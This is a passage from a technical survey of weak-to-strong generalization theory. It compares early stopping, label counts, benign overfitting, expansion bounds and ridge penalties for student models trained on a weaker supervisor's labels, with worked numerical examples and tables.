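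Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − sᵢ) = Σ cᵢ(1 − cᵢ) gᵢ² ≥ 0

This means that lines drawn from the student to the zero function and to the supervisor meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The student must therefore lie within the ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to the supervisor. The truth lies outside this ball, and its squared distance from the nearest point of the ball is

½ (1 + L − √((1 + 3L)(1 − L)))

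This is very close to L² when L is small, and it is never less than three quarters of L², which it equals at L = 2/3. With L = 0.1, as in the example, the limit is 0.0092.

A developer who tries to get past this limit with a chain of students, each labeling the data for the next, will still have a squared error of at least L²/4, however long the chain is. If every student has its own random features, each stage can shrink the function along different directions, so the ball argument no longer applies. But no stage can make the function larger. The supervisor's function has size √(1 − L) and the truth has size 1, so every student is at least 1 − √(1 − L) from the truth. This distance is never less than L/2, and squaring it gives the bound.

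### Students that start from pretrained weights

These limits depend on the student starting at zero, where it can only shrink what the supervisor gives it. A language model starts from pretrained weights. If its coefficient along some direction is s₀ before fine-tuning, the same calculation gives

s(t) = exp(−λt) s₀ + (1 − exp(−λt)) g

A fine-tuned student combines what it already had with what the supervisor provides. Suppose pretraining has given the student in the example a coefficient of 1.2 along the fast direction and 0 along the slow one. Training pulls the fast coefficient down toward 0.9, and it passes through the true value of 1 at about t = 1.1. By then the student has learned only about 1% of the spurious part, and its squared error is about 0.00001, almost a thousand times lower than the limit for a student that starts at zero. Medvedev and colleagues point out that, for this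 reason, their limit does not apply to a fine-tuned student.

Fine-tuning can also do harm, because the first term of the formula decays to zero and with enough training the student loses whatever it knew that the supervisor did not. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same effect in a nonlinear network, where the student learned a hard feature in pretraining that the supervisor lacks. A single training step on the supervisor's labels can teach the student an easy feature while it keeps the hard one, but excessive training can make it forget the hard one. This forgetting may be why some of OpenAI's large chess models solved fewer puzzles after fine-tuning on weak labels than before.

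*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes simulations of a pretrained student over 2,000 training steps. The student has to find one correct direction in a high-dimensional space. The supervisor's direction is near the correct one, and pretraining determines how close the student is at the start. Students with a good starting direction quickly became more accurate than the supervisor, levelled off, and then slowly fell back towards the supervisor's accuracy. A student whose starting direction had a correlation of only 0.1 with the correct one never overtook the supervisor.

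The paper also proves an upper bound on the student's distance from the truth. The bound falls during training and then levels off at a value set by the supervisor's bias and the learning rate, so it explains the early improvement but not the later decline. The decline still makes sense, because the student's labels come from a model of the same form, and only an exact copy of the supervisor fits them perfectly.

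### How precisely training has to stop

In the two-direction example, a wide range of stopping times worked almost equally well. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show that something similar can hold for random-feature networks in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. They use the set-up of Medvedev and colleagues with an infinitely wide student and calculate the student's error at every stopping time as the number of input dimensions d becomes large.

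The formula splits the student's error into squared bias and variance, defined over many supervisors of the same width, each with its own random features and its own student. The squared bias is the error of the average student, and the variance measures how far individual students scatter around that average. During training, bias falls as the students learn the target, while variance rises as each student also learns the peculiarities of its own supervisor. The total error is 1 before training, can fall far below the supervisor's error L during training, and equals L after unlimited training.

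When the target has a single degree, stopping training at a well-chosen time gives the student an error of order L². ReLU networks can therefore also reach the exponent of 2, which is the highest the lower bound allows.

The student needs a time of roughly d^(k+1) to learn patterns of degree k. A supervisor with d^α units can represent patterns of degree below α, and its errors lie mostly in patterns near that edge. Training should therefore end after the student has learned the target's degree and before it reaches the supervisor's edge. The table shows what the formulas give for a target of degree 2 and a supervisor with d⁷ units, whose own error is of order d⁻⁵. (ReLU networks have no patterns of odd degree above 1.)

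| Highest degree learned when training stops | Order of the student's squared error | As a power of L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No gain, worse than the supervisor |
| 2 or 4 | d⁻¹⁰ | L² |
| 6 | d⁻⁷ | L^1.4 |
| 8 or more | d⁻⁵ | L, the same as the supervisor |

Learning degree 4 takes about d² times as long as learning degree 2. With 100 input dimensions, a developer could train about 10,000 times longer than necessary and still get an error of order L². Stopping too early is much worse than stopping somewhat too late, because a student that has not yet learned the target is less accurate than its supervisor.

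A weaker supervisor leaves a narrower window for stopping training. With only d³ units, the supervisor makes errors starting just above the target's degree. A student that stops after degree 2 still reaches L², but one that continues to degree 4, the next it can learn, loses its advantage. This loosely resembles the results of Burns and colleagues, whose language models lost accuracy during training mainly when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. The comparison is only loose because the gap between supervisor and student in their experiments depended on both models.

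Other types of unit give the same result and differ only in which degrees the network can learn. A network with tanh units, for example, learns only odd degrees.

Oliveira and Paquette assume that their networks behave like a simpler model with Gaussian features, which they expect to become accurate as the dimension d grows. Their formulas closely matched simulations with 8, 16 and 28 dimensions. Medvedev and colleagues prove their result without this assumption and for fixed d, but they guarantee an improvement only for much wider supervisors. For a target of degree k, their guarantee requires more than about d^(2k) units, whereas Oliveira and Paquette find an improvement when the number of units is any power of d above k.

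### Targets whose parts need different stopping times

Real tasks have some parts that are easier to learn than others, so Oliveira and Paquette also consider targets that mix several degrees. If the supervisor can represent all of those degrees, any stopping time between the target's highest degree and the supervisor's edge makes the student's error smaller than the supervisor's by a factor that grows as a power of d. The improvement may be smaller than for a single-degree target.

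In one example, the target is mostly a degree-2 pattern, plus a degree-4 part whose squared size is only of order d⁻⁵. The supervisor has d⁵ units, enough to learn both parts, and its error is of order d⁻³. The student could achieve an exponent of 2 if it had to learn either part alone. Here, that exponent would mean a student error of order d⁻⁶, the square of the supervisor's.

When the target contains both the large and the small part, no stopping time avoids both sources of error. If the student stops before learning patterns of degree 4, it misses the small part, which leaves an error of order d⁻⁵. If it trains long enough to learn that part, it also copies the degree-4 errors that the supervisor made in representing the large part. The best possible error remains of order d⁻⁵, which is L^(5/3) and still a large improvement on the supervisor.

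The result is worse when the supervisor cannot represent part of the target. In a second example, the supervisor has d³ units and the degree-4 part of the target has a squared size of order 1/d. The supervisor learns the large part of the target well but misses nearly all of the degree-4 part, which gives it an error of order 1/d. The student's labels therefore lack the missing part. Early stopping can remove the supervisor's errors on the large part, but the student's error is still of order 1/d at every stopping time, so it can improve on the supervisor only by a constant factor.

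The supervisor's error in this second example tends to zero as d grows, so a low error alone does not guarantee a large gain from early stopping.

### When the supervisor's errors are fast to learn

In all these cases of improvement, the errors that the student avoids are slower to learn than the truth. Suppose instead that both directions in the two-direction example have an eigenvalue of 1. The student then learns the truth and the error at the same speed. If it has learned a fraction c of each, its squared error is

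(1 − 0.9c)² + (0.3c)² = 1 − 1.8c + 0.9c²

The student's error keeps falling until c reaches 1, where it equals the supervisor's error of 0.10. The student therefore never does better than its supervisor, and stopping early only raises its error.

If the eigenvalues are swapped, so that the student learns the supervisor's error quickly and the truth slowly, early stopping hurts more. The student's own error first rises slightly, from 1 to about 1.03, because the student picks up the spurious pattern before it learns anything useful. At t = 100 the student's error is still 0.28. Training to the end is again the best choice.

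*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this result for linear regression. The student trains by ordinary gradient descent and sees each example once. At any point in training, it has largely learned the directions whose eigenvalues are above a threshold, but not the others. This threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate and the number of examples.

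In their bound on the student's error, the student inherits the supervisor's error in full along the learned directions, while the supervisor's error along the other directions is multiplied by a small factor. Longer training increases the number of learned directions. The best stopping point in their analysis balances the supervisor's noise that the student has already copied against the remaining noise, which the student has reduced but not removed.

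This result also helps show whether the harm comes from additional training steps or additional labels. With a fixed learning rate, every new example lowers the threshold, and the student copies more of the supervisor's errors. But the developer can lower the learning rate as the number of examples grows to keep the threshold constant. The extra data then reduces the noise in the student's own training without making it copy more of those errors. In this model, at least, more weak labels are harmful only if the student also learns more directions from them.

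Wu and colleagues also consider a supervisor whose features miss some part of the truth that the student could have learned. Even with unlimited data, a student trained on this supervisor's labels has a larger error than one trained on true labels, by half the squared size of the missing part. The factor of one half comes from their definition of error. This result agrees with the second example of Oliveira and Paquette. The calculation assumes that the student starts at zero. A pretrained student that already knows the missing part could keep some of it by stopping early.

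The same reasoning may explain the results that Burns and colleagues got with artificial errors. Random mistakes spread over many directions, most of them slow, so a student can learn the task long before it fits the mistakes. Text length is a simple property that a language model's features probably track strongly. Errors on the longest texts would then lie mostly in fast directions, which would explain why students overfit to them sooner. The added sentence that revealed the supervisor's label may have been faster to learn than the task.

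### Whether real models learn the truth first

The theory describes models with fixed features, while fine-tuning usually changes all of a language model's weights. Wu and colleagues defend this simplification by citing a 2023 study by Malladi and colleagues, which found that a linear model with fixed features can approximately describe how language models change during fine-tuning. Most of the theorems also use squared error, although Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2026 paper by Geng and colleagues that finds a related benefit from stopping early in logistic training, a standard method for classification.

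Wu and colleagues used five pretrained image models to test whether the true answers lie along feature directions that a student learns quickly. They ranked the directions in each model's features by how much the features vary along them, which also determines how fast a linear classifier learns them. They then found the smallest number of top directions that preserved 90% of the model's performance. The better models needed fewer directions, so good pretraining seems to concentrate information about the true answers in the directions that a student learns first.

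In simulations with 100 features, the same researchers confined the truth to between 1 and 50 of the top directions. The student's error was lowest partway through training, and early stopping helped most when the truth occupied few directions.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* provides related evidence from language models. It trained only a linear layer on top of each frozen pretraining checkpoint, which is close to the setting of the theory. Students trained on weak labels did better when a linear probe could read the true answers more accurately from the checkpoint's activations. For the Pythia model on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' results. It also predicted those results better than pretraining loss did. But a probe shows only that the answer is present in the features. If it lies along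 a direction in which the features vary little, the student would still learn it slowly.

Neither set of measurements tests the other half of the condition, that the student learns the supervisor's errors slowly. The size of the gains from early stopping suggests that this is only partly true for language models. In the two-direction example, PGR calculated from squared errors rises from 0 with unlimited training to 89% at the best stopping time. Burns and colleagues gained far less from oracle stopping, partly because their students trained for only a few epochs and had not yet copied everything they could. But if all the supervisor's errors had been slow to learn, the best checkpoint should have come much closer to the results with true labels. Many of the errors were probably about as easy for the student to learn as the task itself, so early stopping could not remove them.

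## When training to convergence does not copy the errors

In the models of the previous section, a student that trained for long enough usually ended up with the supervisor's function, so it had to stop early to keep its advantage. This result depends on the student having unlimited weak labels and being able to represent its supervisor, which Medvedev and colleagues also assume. With labels for every possible input, only the supervisor's function has zero loss, and gradient descent eventually reaches it. A student that has limited labels, or that cannot represent the supervisor's errors, can train to convergence (until the loss stops falling) and still be more accurate than its supervisor.

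### Fitting every label without copying the supervisor

When a linear student has more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit the labels exactly but give different answers on new inputs. Gradient descent starting from zero converges to the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights, which need not reproduce the supervisor's function. Statisticians call it benign overfitting when a model fits the errors in its training labels but hardly repeats them on new inputs.

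Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a simple example. The correct answer y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor's only useful feature mixes y with unrelated noise ζ, which also has variance 1. After training on true labels, it predicts

g = 0.6y + 0.49ζ

Its squared error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from understating y and 0.24 from the noise.

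The student has one feature equal to y and a huge number of faint random features that carry no information about y. It trains on g until it fits the labels almost perfectly. The best weight on y is 0.6, and the student uses the faint features to fit the remaining 0.49ζ. Each training example has a nearly unique combination of faint features, so the student can correct its output on one example with almost no effect on any other input. On new inputs these corrections nearly vanish, so the student predicts 0.6y, and its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16.

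The student fitted both parts of the supervisor's error during training, but afterwards it repeats only the understatement of y, because it can express that part through a feature that works the same way on every input. If the supervisor's error is L, the student's error at convergence is L². That is about the lowest error that a student starting from zero could reach by stopping early in the previous section.

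The student needs enough labels for this. If the faint features have a combined variance of σ² and the student has n labels, the general theorem of Xue and colleagues implies that its weight on y is 0.6/(1 + σ²/n). With n = 10σ², the weight is 0.55 and the squared error is 0.21. With n = σ², the weight drops to 0.3 and the squared error rises to 0.49, which is worse than the supervisor's. In that case the student has memorised most of its labels through the faint features instead of learning the useful one.

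### Learning from labels that are barely better than guesses

In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) prove a more extreme result for yes-or-no questions. As their problem grows, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%, yet a student trained to convergence on enough of its labels approaches 100%. The student's features include all of the supervisor's, so it could have imitated the supervisor perfectly.

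In their model, a small group of features varies more than the rest, and the true answer depends on one of them. The supervisor has few true labels, and the rule it learns combines a trace of the correct feature with a great many irrelevant ones. The important features stand out more clearly for the student. With enough weak labels, it picks up the trace, while the irrelevant part of the rule remains spread over too many faint features to have much effect. The student's accuracy is

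½ + (1/π) arctan(S/C)

Here S is the strength of the correct feature in the student's output and C is the strength of everything else. Accuracy is 53% when S/C is 0.1, 75% when it is 1 and 97% when it is 10. As the problem becomes very large, S/C tends to either zero or infinity, depending on the number of weak labels, so the student jumps from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. In simulations with a supervisor trained on 50 examples, accuracy rose gradually instead.

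The theorem also applies only up to a certain number of weak labels. Wu and Sahai introduced this limit for technical reasons but believe it is close to the true one. They expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its supervisor once it has far more labels than features. They also expect it to do so with fewer labels if the supervisor's mistaken rule lies along a direction that is moderately prominent in the student's features. They have not proved either prediction, but the second may describe language models better than their main theorem does, since those models often learn their supervisor's errors from limited data.

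A student whose features are no better than its supervisor's can outperform the supervisor in some settings, but not in this model.

### The number of labels as a control

Zeinalpour and Najafi study a linear student and a linear supervisor that use the same p features and are trained the same way, to convergence and without a penalty on the weights. The supervisor makes errors because it was trained on a limited number of noisy labels. If the student trains on at least p of the supervisor's labels, it copies the supervisor exactly. If it trains on m labels, where m is less than p, it keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the space spanned by the student's m training inputs.

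On average, the student retains a fraction ℓᵢ of the supervisor's weight along each eigendirection i. These fractions add up to m and are largest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so they act much like the factor 1 − exp(−λt) in early stopping, with the number of labels in place of training time. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, every fraction is m/p and the student gains nothing, just as early stopping gave no benefit when the truth and the error had the same eigenvalue.

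Their simulations used 400 features and a supervisor trained on 200 examples. The variance of the inputs along a direction fell as a power of the direction's rank i.

| Variance along direction i | Variance of the noise in the supervisor's labels | Numbers of weak labels with which the student beat its supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1/i^1.8 | 0.5 | Above about 17 |
| 1/i^1.8 | 2 | All below 400 |
| 1/i^2.2 | 0.5 | Above about 38 |
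| 1/i^2.2 | 2 | One or two, and above about 29 |

In all four cases the student's advantage over its supervisor disappears as the number of labels approaches 400. With too few labels, the student can be worse than its supervisor. The thresholds for too many and too few labels depend on the inputs and on the noise in the supervisor's training data, and a developer without true labels may not know how large that noise is.

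The student's width can also limit copying. Zeinalpour and Najafi show this with the linear version of Medvedev and colleagues' random-feature networks, but they limit the number of weak labels and train the student to convergence. In one setting, 20 of the 400 input dimensions matter for the answer, the supervisor has 16 features, and the student has 320. Their formulas give a gain with roughly 45 to 143 weak labels, no gain between 143 and 649, and another gain above 649. In the upper range, the student has plenty of labels but too few features to reproduce the supervisor exactly, so more labels only make its estimates less noisy.

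Advice to use fewer weak labels would therefore be wrong for some students. The choice of inputs also matters. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) show this in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, using data with a minority group in which a misleading pattern from the majority does not hold. If this group makes up the same share of the supervisor's training data as of the inputs the supervisor labels, the student always improves on its supervisor once it has enough labels. The gain shrinks as the squared difference between the two shares grows, and it can disappear.

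### Easy and hard signals

The same type of network can show harmful overfitting, benign overfitting or a late loss of accuracy, depending on the number of training labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* demonstrates this with inputs made of three patches, like pieces of an image. Two patches contain signals about the answer, and the third is random noise.

An easy signal is a fixed pattern that indicates the answer. A hard signal appears sometimes as a pattern and sometimes as its negative, and both versions indicate the same answer. The supervisor is linear, so the two versions cancel out and it learns almost nothing from them. The student is a two-layer ReLU network, which can detect each version with different units. It could also represent the supervisor exactly, because a pair of ReLU units can form a linear function.

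In the simulations, 40% of inputs contained only easy signals, 30% contained one easy and one hard signal, and 30% contained only hard signals. A linear supervisor can learn the first two groups but has to guess on the third, which limits its accuracy to about 85% (the trained supervisor reached 85.1%). The student can do better because the supervisor uses the easy signals to label the mixed inputs correctly, and the student can learn from those labels what the hard signals mean.

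With 75 weak labels, the student ended up fitting every label, but its accuracy on new inputs stayed close to the supervisor's. With 2,000, it also trained to convergence and became more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers proved that, when data are scarce, the outcome depends on the quantity

n b² h⁴ / (v² d)

where n is the number of weak labels, b the share of mixed inputs, h the strength of the hard signal, v the variance of the noise and d the dimension of a patch. A fully trained student generalizes well if this quantity is above a certain constant and badly if it is below a similar one. For the simulations it works out at about 0.5 with 75 labels and 13.5 with 2,000. Neither of these students needed early stopping, and stopping could not have replaced the labels that the first one lacked.

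With 20,000 labels, the student became nearly perfect on new inputs early in training, while it still matched the weak labels only about as often as the supervisor was right. It was giving the right answers to training examples with wrong labels. With further training, it fitted more of those wrong labels and became less accurate on new inputs. In such runs, accuracy often fell to the supervisor's level or below. The theorem for this case guarantees that a good stopping time exists, but it does not cover the later decline.

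The researchers suggest that the decline comes from an imbalance between the gradients of correctly and wrongly labelled examples. They used the logistic loss, under which each example pulls on the weights with a strength of

1 / (1 + exp(z))

where z is the student's log-odds for the label it was given. At the start z is close to 0, and every example pulls with a strength of 0.5. In 100 inputs, a hard signal occurs about 90 times, because inputs with only hard signals contain two. About 60 of these occurrences have a correct label and 30 a wrong one, so the student at first learns the hard signal correctly.

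Suppose its log-odds for the true answer then reach 6 on the mixed inputs, where the easy signal helps, and 2 on inputs with only hard signals. The mixed inputs now have almost no pull, because the student already fits them. The total pull over all the hard signals is about 4 for the correct labels and 26 for the wrong ones. Further training therefore weakens what the student has learned about the hard signal, and the mixed inputs do little to stop this because the easy signal alone is enough to fit them.

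With 2,000 labels, the student memorises the noise in individual examples early on, so it can then fit the wrong labels one at a time, and their influence fades along with that of the correct labels. With 20,000, it learns the signals before it has memorised much noise, so the wrong labels keep their strong influence. The researchers offer this explanation as intuition. It fits the simulations, but they have not proved it.

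They also tested the effect of data quantity on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They dimmed digits 4–9 to 2% of their brightness, replaced the image borders with noise and joined the images in pairs whose digits were both even or both odd. The task was to classify each pair as even or odd. The supervisor was a small network trained on 500 true labels, and the student was a larger convolutional network. The table shows mean accuracy over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

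| Weak labels | Supervisor | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% (0.45) | 84.62% (3.95) | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% (0.13) | 88.34% (1.28) | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% (1.50) | 88.46% (2.85) | +2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% (0.52) | 87.44% (2.73) | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% (1.39) | 86.55% (1.22) | +0.69 |

Every student trained for 300 epochs and used its whole training set at each step, so all of them took 300 steps. The differences between rows therefore cannot come from extra steps, unlike in the language-model experiments, which could not separate the effect of steps from that of labels. But the results vary so much between runs that the drop after 1,500 labels may be partly chance.

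### Errors that the student cannot fit

Most of the students discussed so far could fit all or nearly all of their training labels. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider students that cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors on their training labels. For such a student, a lower training loss can come with fewer copied errors.

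Their example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly by putting weight on those two words, and it learns nothing else. Lang and colleagues tested a student that was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. Reviews with similar meanings get similar numbers, so this student has difficulty giving opposite answers to a review and a close paraphrase of it.

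Suppose a negative review contains the phrase "an incredible waste of time", and the rule labels it positive. If the student copies this mistake, it will probably also call similar reviews positive, including many that the rule has correctly labelled negative. Copying one error would then create several new disagreements with the labels, so a student trained to minimise disagreement gets a better result by ignoring the mistake.

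This argument needs wrongly labelled reviews to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, a property called expansion. Its strength c compares a set of correctly labelled reviews with the wrongly labelled reviews that have a neighbour in the set. The second group's share of all wrong labels must be at least c times the first group's share of all correct ones, for every sufficiently large set that matters for the student. If the student always gives neighbours the same answer, then

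student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the supervisor's error rate. (The full bound has another term for reviews on which the student's answer changes under paraphrase.) A student that corrects every mistake disagrees with a share α of the labels. The bound can therefore guarantee that such a student beats its supervisor only if c is greater than two thirds.

Lang and colleagues estimated c on IMDb film reviews, using language models to generate paraphrases. The table covers reviews that the rule labelled, and its bound uses a slightly tighter version of the formula. The last three rows give the worst result from five training runs.

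| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the rule | 11% | 33% |
| Expansion c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the labels | 12% | 29% |
| Upper bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but none overall on positive ones, where expansion was weaker. On reviews the rule left unlabelled, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. Estimating c requires true labels, so a developer could not use it to predict these results.

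This protection also depends on the features staying fixed. Fine-tuning a whole language model could let it learn to detect the two words and then copy the rule. When Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to every question, their students similarly learned to repeat it.

### What disagreement guarantees after full training

The simplest guarantee for a fully trained student comes from *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For the squared loss, it proves that

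student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

where disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's answers. In the linear case described in the first section, where it went by the name of misfit, the two sides are equal. The inequality extends this result to any convex set of functions, which is a set that also contains every weighted average of its members. The set must include the truth, and the student must be the member closest to the supervisor.

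Let G be the supervisor, F the fully trained student and T the truth. Writing G − T as (G − F) + (F − T) and squaring gives

‖G − T‖² = ‖G − F‖² + ‖F − T‖² + 2⟨G − F, F − T⟩

The last term is twice the average product of the two differences. Because the set is convex, the student could move a short way from F towards T and stay in the set. F is already the member closest to G, so this move cannot bring the student closer to G. The last term therefore cannot be negative, and dropping it gives the inequality.

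If the student can only approximate the truth to within a squared distance ε and has n weak labels, the bound gains extra terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4). Halving the second term takes 16 times as many labels. In the paper's experiments on artificial data and three sets of molecular measurements, the student's improvement over its supervisor was close to its disagreement with the supervisor. But the extra terms were not negligible. On Lipop, one of the molecular datasets, the researchers tried eight supervisors of different sizes, and the student's average error was always larger than the supervisor's error minus the disagreement. With the best supervisor, it was 1.07 instead of 0.90. The supervisor's error minus the disagreement still identified the most accurate of the eight students, but calculating it requires the supervisor's true error.

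When the researchers swapped the models so that the better one supervised the worse one, the student's disagreement with its supervisor instead matched how much less accurate it was than the supervisor.

A developer cannot use the inequality to decide when to stop training, because it applies only to the function that fits the labels best. In the two-direction example of the previous section, the squared distance between the student and its labels is 0.198 at t = 1. Subtracting this from the supervisor's error of 0.10 gives a negative number, but the student's actual error is 0.186. This disagreement with the labels is even larger before training begins, so a developer who stopped where it was greatest would not train the student at all. At convergence the disagreement is zero and the inequality correctly gives a gain of zero, but it does not show that the error was about a tenth as large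 at t = 7.

A developer could instead limit the size of a linear student's weights and train it to convergence within that limit. The functions the student can still learn form a convex set, so the inequality holds as long as the true function is among them. A tighter limit leaves the student further from the supervisor's labels, which increases the guaranteed gain until the limit excludes the true function and the guarantee no longer holds. The student's disagreement with the supervisor keeps growing past that point, so a developer without true labels cannot tell that the limit is too tight.

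## Weight decay and other penalties compared with stopping early

A penalty on the weights can limit what a student learns in much the same way as early stopping, but it separates quickly learned directions from slowly learned ones less sharply. In fine-tuning, the usual form of weight decay is often too weak to have much effect.

### Ridge regression and early stopping

Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the loss becomes

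½(g − √λ·w)² + ½ρw²

where g is the supervisor's coefficient, w is the student's weight and ρ is the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero at w = √λ·g/(λ + ρ), so a student trained to convergence ends with the coefficient

s = λg / (λ + ρ)

Early stopping at time t gives (1 − exp(−λt))g instead. If ρ = 1/t, the two results are nearly equal along slow directions, where both methods learn a fraction of about λt of the supervisor's coefficient. They differ more along fast directions. When λt = 10, early stopping leaves 0.005% of the coefficient unlearned, while ridge leaves 9%.

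In the earlier two-direction example, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, and the supervisor's coefficients are 0.9 and 0.3.

| Penalty ρ | Fast coefficient (truth 1) | Slow coefficient (truth 0) | Squared error with ridge | Squared error with early stopping at t = 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.750 | 0.014 | 0.063 | 0.0115 |
| 0.05 | 0.857 | 0.050 | 0.0229 | 0.0130 |
| 0.033 | 0.871 | 0.070 | 0.0214 | 0.0162 |
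| 0.01 | 0.891 | 0.150 | 0.034 | 0.046 |

The best penalty gives an error of about 0.0214, twice the error of 0.0106 at the best stopping time. Early stopping at t = 7 keeps 99.9% of the fast coefficient and 7% of the slow one. A ridge penalty weak enough to keep 99.9% of the fast coefficient would also keep 91% of the slow one. The penalty also needs more precise tuning in this example, since errors stay below 0.03 over a sevenfold range of penalties, compared with a 25-fold range of stopping times.

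Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, showed that stopping at time t is exactly equivalent to a ridge penalty with a different strength along each direction:

λ / (exp(λt) − 1)

At t = 7, the ridge strength that matches stopping early is 0.0009 for the fast direction and 0.138 for the slow one. Ordinary ridge has to use the same strength for both.

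### How large the difference can be

Ali and colleagues also compared the two methods on labels with random noise. Their proof uses two inequalities, with x = λt:

exp(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x)

1 − exp(−x) ≤ 1.2985 · x/(1 + x)

Early stopping at time t never leaves more of the truth unlearned than ridge with ρ = 1/t. It lets in at most 1.2985 times as much noise along any direction, or 1.69 times after squaring. Its expected squared error is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge. For predictions on new inputs, this bound has been proved only on average over true functions that are equally likely to point in any direction.

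That assumption favours ridge, which is the best possible method if the truth and the noise are also normally distributed. When both methods are tuned as well as possible, the error of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the two minimum errors differed by 0.4%.

The difference can be much larger when the truth lies mostly in the fast directions. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved that the error of well-timed early stopping is at most a constant factor larger than that of ridge, while even the best ridge penalty can do far worse than early stopping. For example, if the eigenvalues fall as 1/i² and the truth is strongly concentrated in the fast directions, the error of ridge with n examples can fall no faster than about n^(−0.80), whereas early stopping can reach n^(−0.89).

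Statisticians call this limit of ridge regression "saturation". Learning the fast directions accurately requires a weak penalty, which also lets in noise along the slow ones. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions*, proved that saturation also occurs when the number of examples grows as a power of the number of input dimensions, and that it then affects a wider range of targets. Early-stopped gradient flow still reaches the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) similarly reports that, in a numerical experiment on a very smooth target, gradient flow had a smaller maximum error than ridge with ρ = 1/t.

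These guarantees cover only random noise, and for some systematic errors by the supervisor, ridge works better than early stopping. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1, the supervisor's coefficients are both 1, and the true coefficients are 0.91 and 0.5. A ridge penalty of 0.1 recovers the true coefficients almost exactly, while the best stopping time leaves a squared error of about 0.008. A developer without true labels cannot check which pattern the supervisor's errors follow.

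### Correcting a supervisor with too weak a penalty

The student's best penalty also depends on how the supervisor was regularized. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses this for a linear supervisor and a linear student, both trained with ridge regression. The supervisor learns from a limited number of noisy true labels, then labels new inputs for the student. The inputs vary equally in all directions, so the student cannot separate the truth from the errors by how fast it learns them. It can still improve on the supervisor by shrinking the supervisor's function if the supervisor's penalty was too weak and left its weights too large.

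The best penalty for the supervisor is the variance of the noise in its labels multiplied by its ratio of features to examples. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above this value, no student penalty gives the student a lower error than the supervisor. The results below come from the paper's formulas, with 500 features, 2,000 examples for each model and a noise variance of 1, so the supervisor's best penalty is 0.25. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.

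| Supervisor's penalty | Supervisor's error | Student's best penalty | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.23 | 0.263 |
| 0.1 | 0.260 | 0.10 | 0.244 |
| 0.25 | 0.236 | 0 | 0.236 |
| 0.5 | 0.263 | 0 | 0.263 |

The student needs a stronger penalty when the supervisor had a weaker one. Without a penalty, the student copies the supervisor exactly because it has more examples than features. If the supervisor was trained without a penalty, any student penalty below 0.75 improves the student, but even the best one does not fully make up for the supervisor's poor training.

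A student with fewer examples than features fails to learn part of the supervisor's function, even without a penalty. It can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was far enough below its best value. In that case, the student's penalty can be too weak or too strong.

A student can outperform even a supervisor with the best possible penalty if the student's own penalty is lighter along a direction close to the true one. The paper treats this as a simple model of pretraining, which may have made the relevant features more prominent in the student. The benefit depends on the correlation between the lightly penalized direction and the true one. In the table's setting, with the supervisor's penalty at 0.25, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the student's error from 0.236 to about 0.168, while a correlation of 0.5 lowers it by only about 0.003.

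### Effects on scaling laws

The same dependence on the supervisor's training appears when the amount of data grows. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated how fast the supervisor's and student's errors fall with the supervisor's number of true labels, n. Both models use random features and ridge penalties, and the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank.

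If the supervisor has the best possible width and penalty, no student trained on its labels can make the error fall at a faster rate as the number of true labels, n, grows. A student can improve the rate when the supervisor's error comes mainly from noise. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as 1/k², the target is moderately smooth, both models have a very large number of features, and the supervisor's penalty is so weak that its error falls only as n^(−0.2). A student with a suitable penalty and n weak labels can reach n^(−0.67), the best possible rate. With 10,000 true labels, these rates correspond to errors of about 0.16 and 0.002, ignoring constant factors. The student's penalty must grow with n at the same rate as the best penalty for the supervisor.

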